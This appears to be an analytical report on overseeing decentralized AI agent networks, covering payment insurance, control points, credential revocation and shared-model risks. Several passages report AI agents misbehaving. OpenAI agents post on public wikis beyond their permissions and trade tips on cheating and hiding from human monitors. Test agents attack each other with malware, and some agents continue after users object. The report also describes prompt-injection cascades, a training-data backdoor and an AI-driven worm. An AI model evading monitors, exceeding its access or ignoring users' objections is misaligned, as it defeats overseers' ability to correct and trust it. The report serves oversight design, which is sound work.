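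Still, a card company earns more when more agents use its network, so it has less reason to turn rivals away than a shop does. Card networks already let banks sign up millions of small merchants, many of them through payment companies such as Stripe. Small developers could reach customers the same way, by letting a registered wallet make payments for their agents. They would depend on the wallet's operator, but might have several operators to choose from.

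The insurer could also limit its risk without excluding newcomers. In the example above, 100 trial bookings would usually be enough to tell the good agent from the bad one, and the bad one would cost about $2,000 in refunds. The insurer could admit any developer who deposited $2,000 on a trial basis, with a cap on purchases. An insurer that refuses such a deposit probably has a reason other than avoiding losses.

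### What x402 shows about payment without insurance

x402 is the best evidence that agents can pay one another without a card company's approval. In the payments that Ramji and colleagues used to test Anduin, 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 sellers over 157 days, for a total of $6.1 million. By their figures, the next-largest system for payments between machines, MPP, handled about $270,000.

Although there are many payments, they total only about $39,000 a day, enough for 97 of the $400 flights, and the average payment was 9 cents. Cards would be a poor choice for most of these purchases because card fees often include a fixed charge of around 30 cents. Buyers can also stop using a seller that cheats them of a cent, so x402 works without a gatekeeper mainly where nobody needs insurance. Its record is therefore little evidence of whether people would use it for flights.

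It also depends on companies the buyer doesn't see. Most of the payments used Circle's USDC, and facilitators usually submit them to the blockchain. An agent still needs somebody to accept and pass on its money, although these companies, unlike American Express, don't decide which agents are good enough to book a flight.

A company could add insurance to x402. For a $400 flight, it could sell cover, hold the payment until the customer confirms the booking, or refund her when a signed instruction shows an error. Ramji and colleagues note that existing services in which a third party judges the work can have minimums of $1, which is a hundred times the typical payment but a small part of the price of a flight. Stablecoins remove the card company from the payment, but any insurer or other company that promises refunds would have the same reason as American Express to vet the agents that are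 buying.

### Several insurers on one protocol

Several companies can compete to insure agents' purchases while an open protocol carries the customer's instruction. Visa (2026) says that its Intelligent Commerce Connect service, which was still in a pilot in April, works with different networks and protocols. American Express's developer kit also supports several protocols, and ChatGPT Wallet accepts cards from American Express, Mastercard and Visa. A merchant that can read one kind of signed mandate doesn't need a new system for each insurer.

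Competition among insurers could protect small developers. Suppose five insurers each wrongly refuse 30% of good newcomers. If their mistakes are independent, all five would refuse only about one good newcomer in 400. If they use the same test or share a list of rejected agents, they make the same mistakes, and as many as 30% are shut out. EMVCo, the card networks' joint standards body, is considering shared tools for checking agents. These would save developers from registering several times, but a developer refused under a shared system would have no alternative.

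Bad agents can try several insurers too. If five insurers each independently catch 90% of them, about 41% will still get past at least one. This does little harm if the insurer that admits an agent also pays for its errors, because the insurer then has to check more carefully or charge more. It does much more harm if the merchant pays, since a lax insurer could collect fees while merchants covered the losses. Today's card rules often have this weakness, because a registered agent can make a bad choice and leave the merchant with the dispute.

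An open network can support several insurers only if customers are also free to choose between them. At present, a customer's card and assistant mostly determine her insurer, and neither AP2 nor the Agentic Commerce Protocol requires an assistant to offer every payment system. An assistant's maker could accept only the insurer that pays it the most, much as it can ask a shop to pay for a recommendation.

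The Porto guesthouse needs less of this than an airline does. A €20 deposit puts only €20 of the guest's money at risk. The deposit could go by stablecoin to an owner she doesn't know, and she could pay the rest by card at the front desk after seeing the room.

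## Where a harmful agent can be stopped

An ordinary commercial agent depends on about seven control points, which are places in a network where some party can observe, block or halt its activity. A card network, for example, can stop an agent from spending money by refusing its payments. An agent doesn't need a card to spread false information or trick another agent, but other parties can stop it at other control points.

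| Control point | Who can act | What they can see | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that runs the language model | The text that goes into and out of the model | The agent's planning | Orders already placed; agents on other models |
| Computer host | The cloud company, or whoever owns the machine | The customer's account, computing use and traffic | The agent's software on that host | Agents on other hosts |
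| Network and domain services | Internet providers, domain registrars, and network companies such as Cloudflare | Addresses and traffic, sometimes with its content | Contact through that connection or name | The software itself, which keeps running |
| Registry | The registry's operator | The agent's listing and complaints about it | Discovery by new customers there | Dealings with anyone who has the address |
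| Identity issuer | The body that issued the agent's credential | Who applied for it | Dealings with parties that require the credential | Dealings with parties that don't check |
| Payment rail | Banks, card networks, wallets and some stablecoin issuers | Amounts, payers, payees and disputes | Payments on that rail | Anything that needs no payment |
| Site or agent it deals with | The owner of that site or agent | Everything the agent does there | Access to that one site or agent | Dealings with everybody else |

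The model provider can usually stop more of a harmful agent's activity than anyone else can, because the agent can't plan its next step without a model. But the provider sees only text, and an agent that takes bookings for a guesthouse that doesn't exist writes much the same messages as an honest booking agent. A guest who arrives and finds no guesthouse knows it was a fraud, but on her own she can only stop dealing with the agent and complain.

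### The argument from lost control points

The safety argument against a decentralized web of agents has three premises:

1. Some agents will cause harm.
2. Stopping them takes a party that can see the harm and has the authority to act.
3. Decentralization removes such parties.

If all three hold, harmful agents will keep going for longer on a decentralized network than on a centralized one.

Some agents will almost certainly cause harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents in which agents failed their users or other people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that incidents are increasing, and that agents often comply more readily with harmful requests than the same models do as chatbots. Neither source gives an incident rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents complete without trouble. But even if only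 one agent in 10,000 is harmful, a network of ten million agents would have 1,000 harmful ones.

### Harm that arises between agents

Agents can also cause harm together that none of them would cause alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination between agents that share a goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion between agents that should compete.

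A real example of collusion between programs comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted price-setting software from 2017. The software raised margins by 28% where two stations competed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, puts the rise at roughly 36% where two or three stations competed. The programs could not communicate with each other. Each had probably learned that cutting prices gained it nothing because its rival would match any cut.

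These programs weren't built on language models, but they operated in a real market. None of the seven control points would have helped much, because no program did anything that its host or payment company would have recognised as wrong. Economists could find the pattern because German stations have to report their prices to a public authority, which can see the whole market without running it.

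In a cascade, an error or a malicious instruction passes from agent to agent. Hammond's team had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer factual questions about them. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, without any attempt to mislead. Hammond and colleagues also describe a simulation of up to a million agents in which a single manipulated image spread harmful instructions to the whole network. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the network's size.

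Exponential growth leaves people little time to react. If the number of compromised agents doubles every five minutes, one compromised agent grows to 64 after half an hour, 4,096 after an hour and more than a million after 100 minutes. An operator who halts the network after an hour instead of half an hour has 64 times as many agents to repair.

Both experiments used models that are now old, and both were closed tests, as were the newer ones. In an Anthropic test from August 2026, agents on one virtual machine each had to convert the same software into a different programming language, without knowing about the others. None had a harmful task, but within four hours they were attacking each other with self-replicating malware, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*. Researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL have also shown that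 harmful instructions can spread from one agent to another without further human help (it-daily's *Contagious Prompts*).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, called evidence of such failures in deployed systems limited. The later tests show that agents can do serious damage to each other, but give little indication of how often this would happen on an open network. Agents there would have many different owners and run different software, which might slow a cascade. But they might also run on the same few models, in which case an instruction that fools one agent could fool many.

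### Who noticed the agents on a German wiki

A case from the open web is a better test of whether stopping agents takes a single party that can both see what they are doing and has the authority to stop them. In May 2026, AI agents began posting on DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers that anyone could edit. They belonged to OpenAI and were supposed to be answering difficult research questions. The outside researchers who reported the case think OpenAI allowed the agents to read the web but not to post on it. The agents still used the wiki as a message board, and Fortune (2026) reports that they exchanged tips on cheating and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. They made more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months.

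Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the dates. A moderator of the wiki noticed the posts on 2 June. The activity fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had intervened, and returned briefly on 1 and 2 July. According to Reuters, the outside researchers found the edits only in late August, while looking for unauthorised agent activity. They published their findings in early September.

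The moderator could see the posts but had no authority over the agents. OpenAI had that authority, but it either didn't see what was happening or took weeks to stop it. Outsiders had to work out whose agents they were. According to SiliconANGLE, the evidence was that two agents had names containing "OpenAI" or "OAI" and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses. A wiki's moderator can't look up which customer used an address at a given time, as a cloud host can.

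Reuters later reported that the agents had used at least ten more sites, whose owners didn't return its messages. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers were finding these sites. OpenAI said it had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents.

One company ran all the agents, so decentralization didn't cause this delay. A single party with authority is of little use if it isn't watching, or if the people who notice a problem can't reach it. But the case also supports the safety argument, because if OpenAI did intervene, one company's decision ended nearly all the activity on the wiki. Nobody could have made that decision if the agents had belonged to thousands of unconnected people.

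Someone who can see what an agent is doing and has the authority to stop it can still fail to do so. In 60 of the 695 incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, nobody intervened in time, for example because the agent completed an important action without pausing for approval. In another 42, somebody tried to stop the agent or hand the task to a person, but failed. In 25 of those, the agent carried on or made matters worse after the user had objected. Telling an agent to stop is therefore less reliable than cutting off its model, its computer or its access.

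Many parties can also stop a harmful agent without a central authority if each refuses to deal with it and warnings reach them before the agent does. Nobody can shut down every spammer, but mail providers keep most spam out of people's inboxes by each refusing it separately. Suppose a dishonest agent takes €50 from each of 1,000 guesthouse owners, and each owner blocks it only after losing the money. The total loss is €50,000. If the first ten victims can warn all the others in time, the loss is €500.

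### Protocols, hosting and open-weight models

Whether decentralization removes the parties that could stop an agent depends on what is decentralized.

A decentralized protocol does not by itself remove any of the seven control points. Two agents that communicate through A2A may both run on a commercial model in a commercial cloud and pay by card, and the model provider, the cloud provider and the card company can each still cut them off. Unlike a platform, a permissionless network has no operator that admits agents and can end all of an agent's dealings there at once.

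Decentralized hosting divides the host's authority among many companies or people. Each can still stop the agents on its own machines, but all of them must act to stop a problem that affects every host. If a faulty update makes agents at 20 hosts misbehave, and each host has a 90% chance of acting within a day, there is only about a 12% chance that all 20 will. In practice, agent hosting is far from decentralized, and Cloudflare alone could have made most of the MCP servers in Sohail's survey unreachable.

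If the owner runs the agent on a home computer, the owner is also the host. An outsider who wants the computer switched off needs the cooperation of the owner, the police or a court. Internet providers, payment companies and the sites the agent visits can still refuse to serve it.

Open-weight models remove the model provider as a control point. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone can download and run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers can't recall these models once people have copies, and can't make users install a safer version. Users can also remove safeguards more easily and run the models where nobody monitors them. Sites that offer downloads can take a model down, which deters casual misuse but doesn't affect existing copies. The same report describes open weights as valuable for research,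 for keeping data private, and for people who couldn't afford to train a model.

Losing the provider as a point where a harmful agent can be stopped matters because open-weight models are capable. By the end of 2025, the best ones were less than a year behind the best closed models. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a self-spreading program that runs on open-weight models, so no provider can switch it off. *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the program compromised nearly three quarters of a simulated corporate network in a week.

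An agent can have one of these kinds of openness without the others. A walled garden's operator can expel an agent that runs on an open-weight model, and a closed model's provider can cut off an agent that works on a completely open network. The safety argument is strongest for an agent that runs on an open-weight model, on its owner's machine and on a network without an operator. It is weak for most of today's consumer agents. OpenAI's dots, for example, run on OpenAI's model and on cloud computers, and would still do so even if they could deal with every business on the web.

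### Three tiers of governance

A report by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, sorts deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Solomon (2026) presents the report on behalf of the Australian government in *When AI agents interact*.

- Singular governance. One organisation runs every agent, as when an insurer's agents process its claims. It can see and stop all of them.
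- Federated governance. Agents from several organisations meet under agreed rules. Each organisation controls its own agents, and the rules can require shared logs, joint tests and the suspension of members.
- Open environments. Agents meet on public infrastructure without a common authority. Each organisation can stop only its own agents.

The middle tier includes more than federations in the usual sense, because a single company can set the rules. A marketplace that admits outside sellers' agents on its own terms is one example, so even the operator of a walled garden seldom has full control of every agent inside it.

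An example in the report shows how a change to an agent's authority can fail to reach it in time. A company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on servers. While the agent negotiates over several days, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in its own system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. The company can't cancel the deal alone, because the seller has a binding agreement. In a marketplace it can use the dispute process, but an open environment may not have one.

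The chapter on open environments covers failures that spread through things agents share. A compromised tool in a popular registry could reach agents at dozens of otherwise unconnected organisations. Colluding agents, or one party using false identities, could influence the reputation scores that newcomers rely on. A few successful agents could gain lasting control over shared resources. A population of agents could acquire abilities that none of its members has, or drift into a shorthand that people can't read. The chapter also covers agents that copy themselves and keep running without anyone's permission.

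The evidence for these failures is uneven. Researchers have demonstrated attacks through poisoned tools, and false identities are an old problem, but Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen agents reshape their own infrastructure at scale. They also cite experiments in which agents were bad at recognising an enemy. In a version of the game Werewolf, agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, whereas among competent human players each side wins about half the time. In another experiment, one persuasive hostile agent reduced the accuracy of a group's answers by 10 to 40 percentage points. These were also closed games and debates, but agents on an open network would have to make the same judgement about every stranger.

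An organisation has two ways to protect itself in an open environment. It can give its agent a narrow task and few permissions, so that the agent can do little damage even if someone deceives it. Or it can deploy a more capable agent and join others in adopting voluntary standards for identity and reputation. In both cases, the report advises it to treat every other agent as untrusted, limit what is at stake in each interaction, and cap how fast its own agent can act and spend. These precautions are sensible, but they protect only the organisation that takes them and don't stop a stranger's agent from harming somebody else.

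Stopping harm across the whole network would take functions that, according to the report, nobody provides.

| Function | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Technical standards for agents' credentials | An issuer that most parties trust, and a reliable way to announce that a credential is no longer valid |
| Reputation | Rating systems | One that resists false identities and rewards people for reporting bad experiences |
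| Emergency halt | Circuit breakers in stock markets, and response teams for computer security | A way to halt a cascade across several platforms, and legal protection for whoever does it |
| Monitoring | Monitoring inside each organisation or platform | A view of agents that belong to no common platform |
| Readable communication | Tools for logging what one's own agents write | Anyone responsible for keeping messages between agents readable |

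The emergency halt is probably the hardest of these to provide. Trading algorithms contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which US shares briefly lost roughly $1 trillion in value. An exchange can pause trading during such a fall because it runs the market and its rules allow a pause. On an open network, the operators of registries, clouds and payment systems would each have to pause their own part, and honest businesses might sue them for lost sales.

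The report leaves out two important cases: owners who deliberately break rules they have agreed to, and dealings between two consumers' agents. The functions it describes as missing from an open environment are those that would have to cover the whole network. Local powers remain, since a cloud company can still switch off a customer's agent and a bank can still refuse a payment.

### One fraudulent guesthouse in three settings

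Suppose an agent offers rooms at a Porto guesthouse that doesn't exist and takes a €20 deposit from 30 people a day. It can do this on one company's platform, in a federation of approved firms, or on an open network, running an open-weight model on a machine its owner controls.

| | One platform | Federation | Owner's machine on an open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices | The platform, from complaints or from odd patterns across its bookings | The member firm whose customer complains | Guests, and later a directory or payment company that collects complaints |
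| Who can act | The platform | The member that admitted the agent, and the federation if its rules allow | Each directory, assistant, network company and payment company for itself; the police or a court for the machine |
| How soon after the first complaint | About four hours | About three days | Days for each company, and perhaps a month until most have acted |
| What stops | The listing, messages and payments together | Dealings with all members | One channel at a time |
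| Deposits taken after the first complaint | €100 | €1,800 | Up to €18,000 |

The times are rough guesses, and a badly run platform can easily be slower than a well-run federation. With these numbers, the fraud takes 180 times as much after the first complaint on the open network as it does on the platform.

But if guests book two months ahead and nobody checks the guesthouse before they arrive, the agent collects deposits for 60 days, or €36,000, before the first complaint in all three settings. The total is then €36,100 on the platform and up to €54,000, about 50% more, on the open network. A platform prevents far more of the loss by checking the guesthouse before listing it, or by holding deposits until guests arrive, than by only reacting quickly. An open network could copy both protections, because a directory's operator can visit the guesthouses it lists and an assistant can insist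 on payment at the front desk.

Such checks are much less effective against a cascade, which may start with an honest agent that has passed all of them. The platform's operator can limit the spread by pausing every message on its system. On the open network, each owner would have to disconnect their own agent, which would be slow because most owners would be asleep or at work when the warning came.

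## Oversight without a single operator

On an open network, hosts, shops and payment companies can refuse a harmful agent only if they know whose it is and hear about the harm in time. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the shared systems this requires to traffic lights, which make roads safer no matter how well people have learned to drive. The main proposals would tie each agent to a responsible party, limit what it may do, let somebody withdraw its permission, collect reports of harm and place duties on hosts.

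### Who is responsible for an agent

Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each running copy of an agent, which has its own user, history and tools. Identifying the software isn't enough, because an honest guesthouse and a fraudulent one may run the same software on the same model. Somebody would verify the owner's legal identity and link it to that copy. Other agents could report the identifier without seeing the owner's name, and whoever keeps the records could reveal the owner if, for example, a criminal investigation required it.

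With such identifiers, the moderator of DseWiki could have reported a number, and outsiders wouldn't have had to guess whose agents were posting. An identifier can also link an agent to the helper agents it creates across several sites, which a login for one site can't do. But leaked records would show attackers which agents handle valuable business, and people who fear exposure may be less willing to report wrongdoing. Pattison and colleagues suggest that on sites people can visit anonymously, an agent should by default prove only that somebody has authorised it.

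Auditors could also certify that an agent is safe, but the certificate is only useful if they actually check the agent. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without doing the checks it claimed to do. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without one.

### Permission with limits

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard that lets people log in to one site with an account from another. The researcher's assistant could book her Lisbon hotel like this:

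1. She logs in to an identity provider, such as the company that runs her email account, and registers the assistant there.
2. She signs a delegation token, a small file that refers to her identity and the assistant's. It gives the limits, for example €300 for a hotel, the date when the permission ends, and an address where others can check whether she has withdrawn it.
3. The hotel checks the signatures, the limits and the permission's status before it accepts the booking.

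The hotel's software can then refuse to sell a €900 suite under this permission, even if a web page has tricked the assistant into ordering one. South and colleagues want ordinary software to enforce the limits, because a language model may misread a phrase such as "sensitive data". A model can translate the user's wishes into precise rules, but she should approve them. Systems also shouldn't ask for approval too often, or people will stop reading what they approve.

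If the assistant hands part of the job to another agent, cryptography can stop that agent from gaining wider permissions, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains. This doesn't by itself limit total spending, because an assistant with a €300 limit could give five agents the same limit and they could spend €1,500 between them. The system in *Provable Authority* (2026) reserves the amount of each purchase against a combined limit before the purchase goes ahead, but somebody then has to keep the running total.

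Parts of these proposals are already in use, mostly in payments. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the shop and both banks see that an agent made the purchase. Visa's expiry dates and the Poppy draft's read-only permissions are other examples. Agents that people run themselves are harder to cover, because a commercial platform can issue identifiers to its own agents but has no reason to issue them to anyone else's. Agents don't yet have an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, which largely solved a similar problem for websites by issuing free certificates automatically.

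### Following one revocation

Suppose the researcher discovers at noon that a web page has tricked her assistant, and she withdraws its permission. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide what has to happen next into six stages:

1. The issuer records the withdrawal.
2. The issuer's system queues a signed notice.
3. A receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver verifies and stores it.
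5. Every gateway, a program that admits or refuses an agent's requests to use a tool, begins to refuse the agent.
6. The agent has no further effect.

They tested this on 16 cloud computers with Keycloak, a free login server that has an experimental feature for sending such notices. Two receivers each served four gateways. When the researchers cut the link between one receiver and its gateways, both receivers still acknowledged and stored the notice. But the four cut-off gateways admitted 112 of the 225 requests, and each admitted request changed a file or a database. This shows that an issuer can hold a receipt for every notice while half the gateways still let the agent in. The test doesn't measure how often real systems fail, because the number admitted was the same in all 30 rounds only because the researchers had assigned exactly 112 requests to those gateways.

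Liu, Yu and Zhang also tested a live agent on ten tasks. When every gateway had received the revocation notice, the gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later requests. When some hadn't received it, the gateways admitted 344 requests, which caused 145 changes. The researchers therefore count a revocation as complete only once every gateway on a fixed list has confirmed it and no further effects have appeared during a set period. An open network has no complete list of gateways, because a hotel can join without telling the researcher's identity provider.

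A hotel that missed the notice might still sell the assistant a room at 12:05. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that under common law a principal can remain bound to someone who dealt with her agent in good faith and didn't know she had revoked its authority. She might therefore have to pay for the room.

The hotel could ask the issuer at every booking whether the credential has been revoked. This gives the most current answer but adds a delay, which can grow with the number of agents in the chain. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the delay as acceptable in most cases. The hotel could instead download a list of revoked credentials periodically, but it would miss any revocation since the last download.

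Permissions can also expire quickly. If they last an hour, a revoked agent can continue for only 30 minutes on average, even at hotels that check only the expiry time. But ten million agents would need 240 million renewals a day, and Reid and colleagues note that frequent renewal doesn't suit agents that run for a long time. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a variant for groups of agents, in which helpers lose their permission unless the agent above them regularly proves it is still active.

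Revocation can also stop too much. If two people's assistants use the same translation agent, cancelling its credential cuts off both people. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing a single delegation instead, so the agent could keep working for the other person.

### What happened with website certificates

Certificate authorities have handled revocation on the web for decades. An authority issues a certificate vouching that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website, and revokes it if, for example, someone steals the key. In April 2014 a software bug called Heartbleed let attackers steal keys from many servers. Authorities revoked more than 80,000 certificates within a week, but the checks in major browsers could still leave users exposed to impostors, as Mutton reported in *Certificate revocation* (2014).

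*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that certificate authorities had revoked 8% of the certificates that websites were presenting to visitors. Checking for revocation took time and bandwidth, and mobile browsers didn't check at all. Most browsers that did check accepted the certificate if they got no answer, so an attacker who controlled the connection could block the answer and have a revoked certificate accepted. Refusing certificates when no answer came would have shut out honest sites, since the revocation lists were often unavailable. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) cites a three-month study in which only 86.1% of the locations where authorities published these lists were available.

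Live checks also told the authority which sites a person visited. Let's Encrypt shut down its live service in August 2025, mainly for this reason, and now publishes only lists (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* describes how the industry made live checks optional and turned to certificates that can last as little as six days. With a six-day certificate, a thief can use a stolen key for less than a week, even if nobody checks a list.

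Agents could check for revocation more often than browsers do, because a two-second delay matters less when nobody is waiting for a page to load. But the issuer would learn about every hotel, clinic and lawyer the assistant contacted. Hotels may also have little reason to check, since checking may lose them a sale and the customer may bear the loss if they don't. A law that treated hotels as notified once a revocation was published would give them a reason to check.

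### Reports of harm and duties on hosts

Nobody revokes a credential until someone notices a problem, and hosts and model companies may not see what an agent does to other people. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that the people and agents the agent deals with report its identifier. No intermediary monitors agents on home computers, so such reports may be the main source of information about them. However, attackers can send thousands of false reports, and existing schemes don't commit any government or company to respond. Reid and colleagues report that Project NANDA at MIT is building a registry that would share incident counts and other signals across many operators, though colluding agents could distort these too.

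Hosts could have a duty to verify their customers, record who runs each agent and stop an agent on a valid request. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adds that whoever stops an agent should also be able to stop the tasks it has passed to others, so somebody has to track those tasks. It also proposes automatic circuit breakers, which would first slow suspicious agents or charge them more, and pause the whole system only in an emergency. Chan and colleagues suggest that websites give agents a separate entrance that the sites could close during an outbreak while people keep using them.

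Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a market kept apart from the open internet, with a central directory and a verified legal owner for every agent. They accept that it needs some central enforcement. The plan isn't designed for a network that anyone can join, and would suit a federation better.

### The power to exclude

The power to revoke credentials can stop fraud, but it can also be misused. A company that issues credentials and sells its own assistant might declare a rival's agent unsafe, and a government might order issuers to cut off the agents a newspaper uses to collect documents. Even people acting in good faith can misjudge a case. If a consumer group's agents file 5,000 valid refund claims in a day, the airline may mistake them for an attack. Tomašev and colleagues warn that anyone who gained control of the central enforcement system, including a group of AI agents,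 could disable the safety measures or use them to attack others.

With several issuers, as with several insurers, an owner refused by one can try another, whether that owner is honest or a fraudster. The weakest issuer may also endanger everybody. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created a false certificate for Google, which wasn't a DigiNotar customer. Browser makers soon stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. A large authority is harder to remove because so many honest sites depend on it, a problem that *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* calls "too big to be revoked". Google announced in 2017 that its browser would stop trusting certificates from Symantec, a much larger authority, and didn't finish until late 2018.

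Publishing the grounds for a decision makes abuse easier to spot, and Pattison and colleagues also want platforms to do this. Tomašev and colleagues want to keep the exact triggers secret, because an agent that knew them could stay just below them. An issuer could get most of the benefit of both by explaining each decision afterwards without publishing the trigger in advance. If the issuer had to write the explanation before acting, a harmful agent might have several more hours to operate.

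Appeals don't have to delay the first response. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates suspended credentials from retired ones and preserves the records, so an issuer can suspend an agent immediately and reinstate it later. An honest owner whose agent is suspended by mistake may still lose several days' bookings.

Requiring several overseers to agree reduces mistakes but takes longer. Suppose five overseers judge each accused agent independently. Each overseer has a 10% chance of voting to exclude an honest agent and an 80% chance of voting within an hour to exclude a harmful one.

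| Votes needed | Accused honest agents excluded | Harmful agents excluded within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.97% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 94% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

The best threshold depends on how fast the harm grows. The fake guesthouse in Porto takes €600 a day in deposits, so an extra hour of discussion costs its victims about €25. In a fast cascade, the same hour could multiply the number of compromised agents by thousands. A reasonable compromise would let any one overseer suspend an agent for a day but require three votes to exclude it permanently. The rules would also have to stop one overseer from repeatedly suspending the same agent.

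### Why many operators may be safer

Relying on a single operator is also risky. If someone breaks into the operator's revocation service, or the operator installs a faulty update, every honest agent may stop at once, or harmful ones may keep running. Zhang and colleagues cite resistance to such failures as one reason to connect agents directly, though their evidence so far consists of simulations and a prototype.

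An operator that can halt every agent also has power over the shops, newspapers and political campaigns that rely on them. A government could silence a group with one order to that operator, whereas if there were many operators, it would have to pressure many of them. Tomašev and colleagues treat concentrated power as a safety problem too, because an owner or group of agents with enough money and computing power could resist correction. They recommend several independent overseers, each with authority to investigate and intervene.

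Open networks also let outsiders look for problems. Researchers could find the posts by OpenAI's agents on DseWiki because the wiki was public. If the agents had exchanged the same messages inside a company's private system, probably only that company could have found them.

These arguments are strongest against a single operator for the whole network and weaker against half a dozen competing walled gardens, because a failure or a political order at one would leave the others running. But outsiders would still see little of what happened inside any of them.

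### When many operators share a few models

Having many operators protects a network only if they don't all fail together. Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect their layers of defence to be robust if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. But thousands of operators may depend on a few models, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have most of the market for AI agents. Reid and colleagues add that on an open network, people who deploy agents can't see how many others rely on the same model.

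Different models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study used test questions, so its results are only indirect evidence about agents at work.

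A fault in a model can also spread to every organisation that builds agents on it. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers poisoned a small part of the data for a model's additional training. The hidden fault survived later training and leaked confidential information with a success rate of over 80%. Tools may share faults too, because coding agents now write many of them. The share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

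Shared models would also undermine the voting rule. If all five overseers used the same model and always made the same mistakes, a three-vote threshold would exclude 10% of the accused honest agents instead of 0.9%. It would also miss 20% of harmful agents within the hour instead of 6%.

This weakens the case for many operators, but it doesn't favour a single operator, which might well run everything on one model too. A shared model also has an advantage, because its maker can correct a fault at once for every customer who doesn't run their own copy. The network could require each agent's identifier to name its model, which would show how many agents one fault could reach. Owners could lie about this, and checking millions of agents would be difficult. It would be much easier to check that five overseers use different models, though models from different companies may still make the same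 mistakes.
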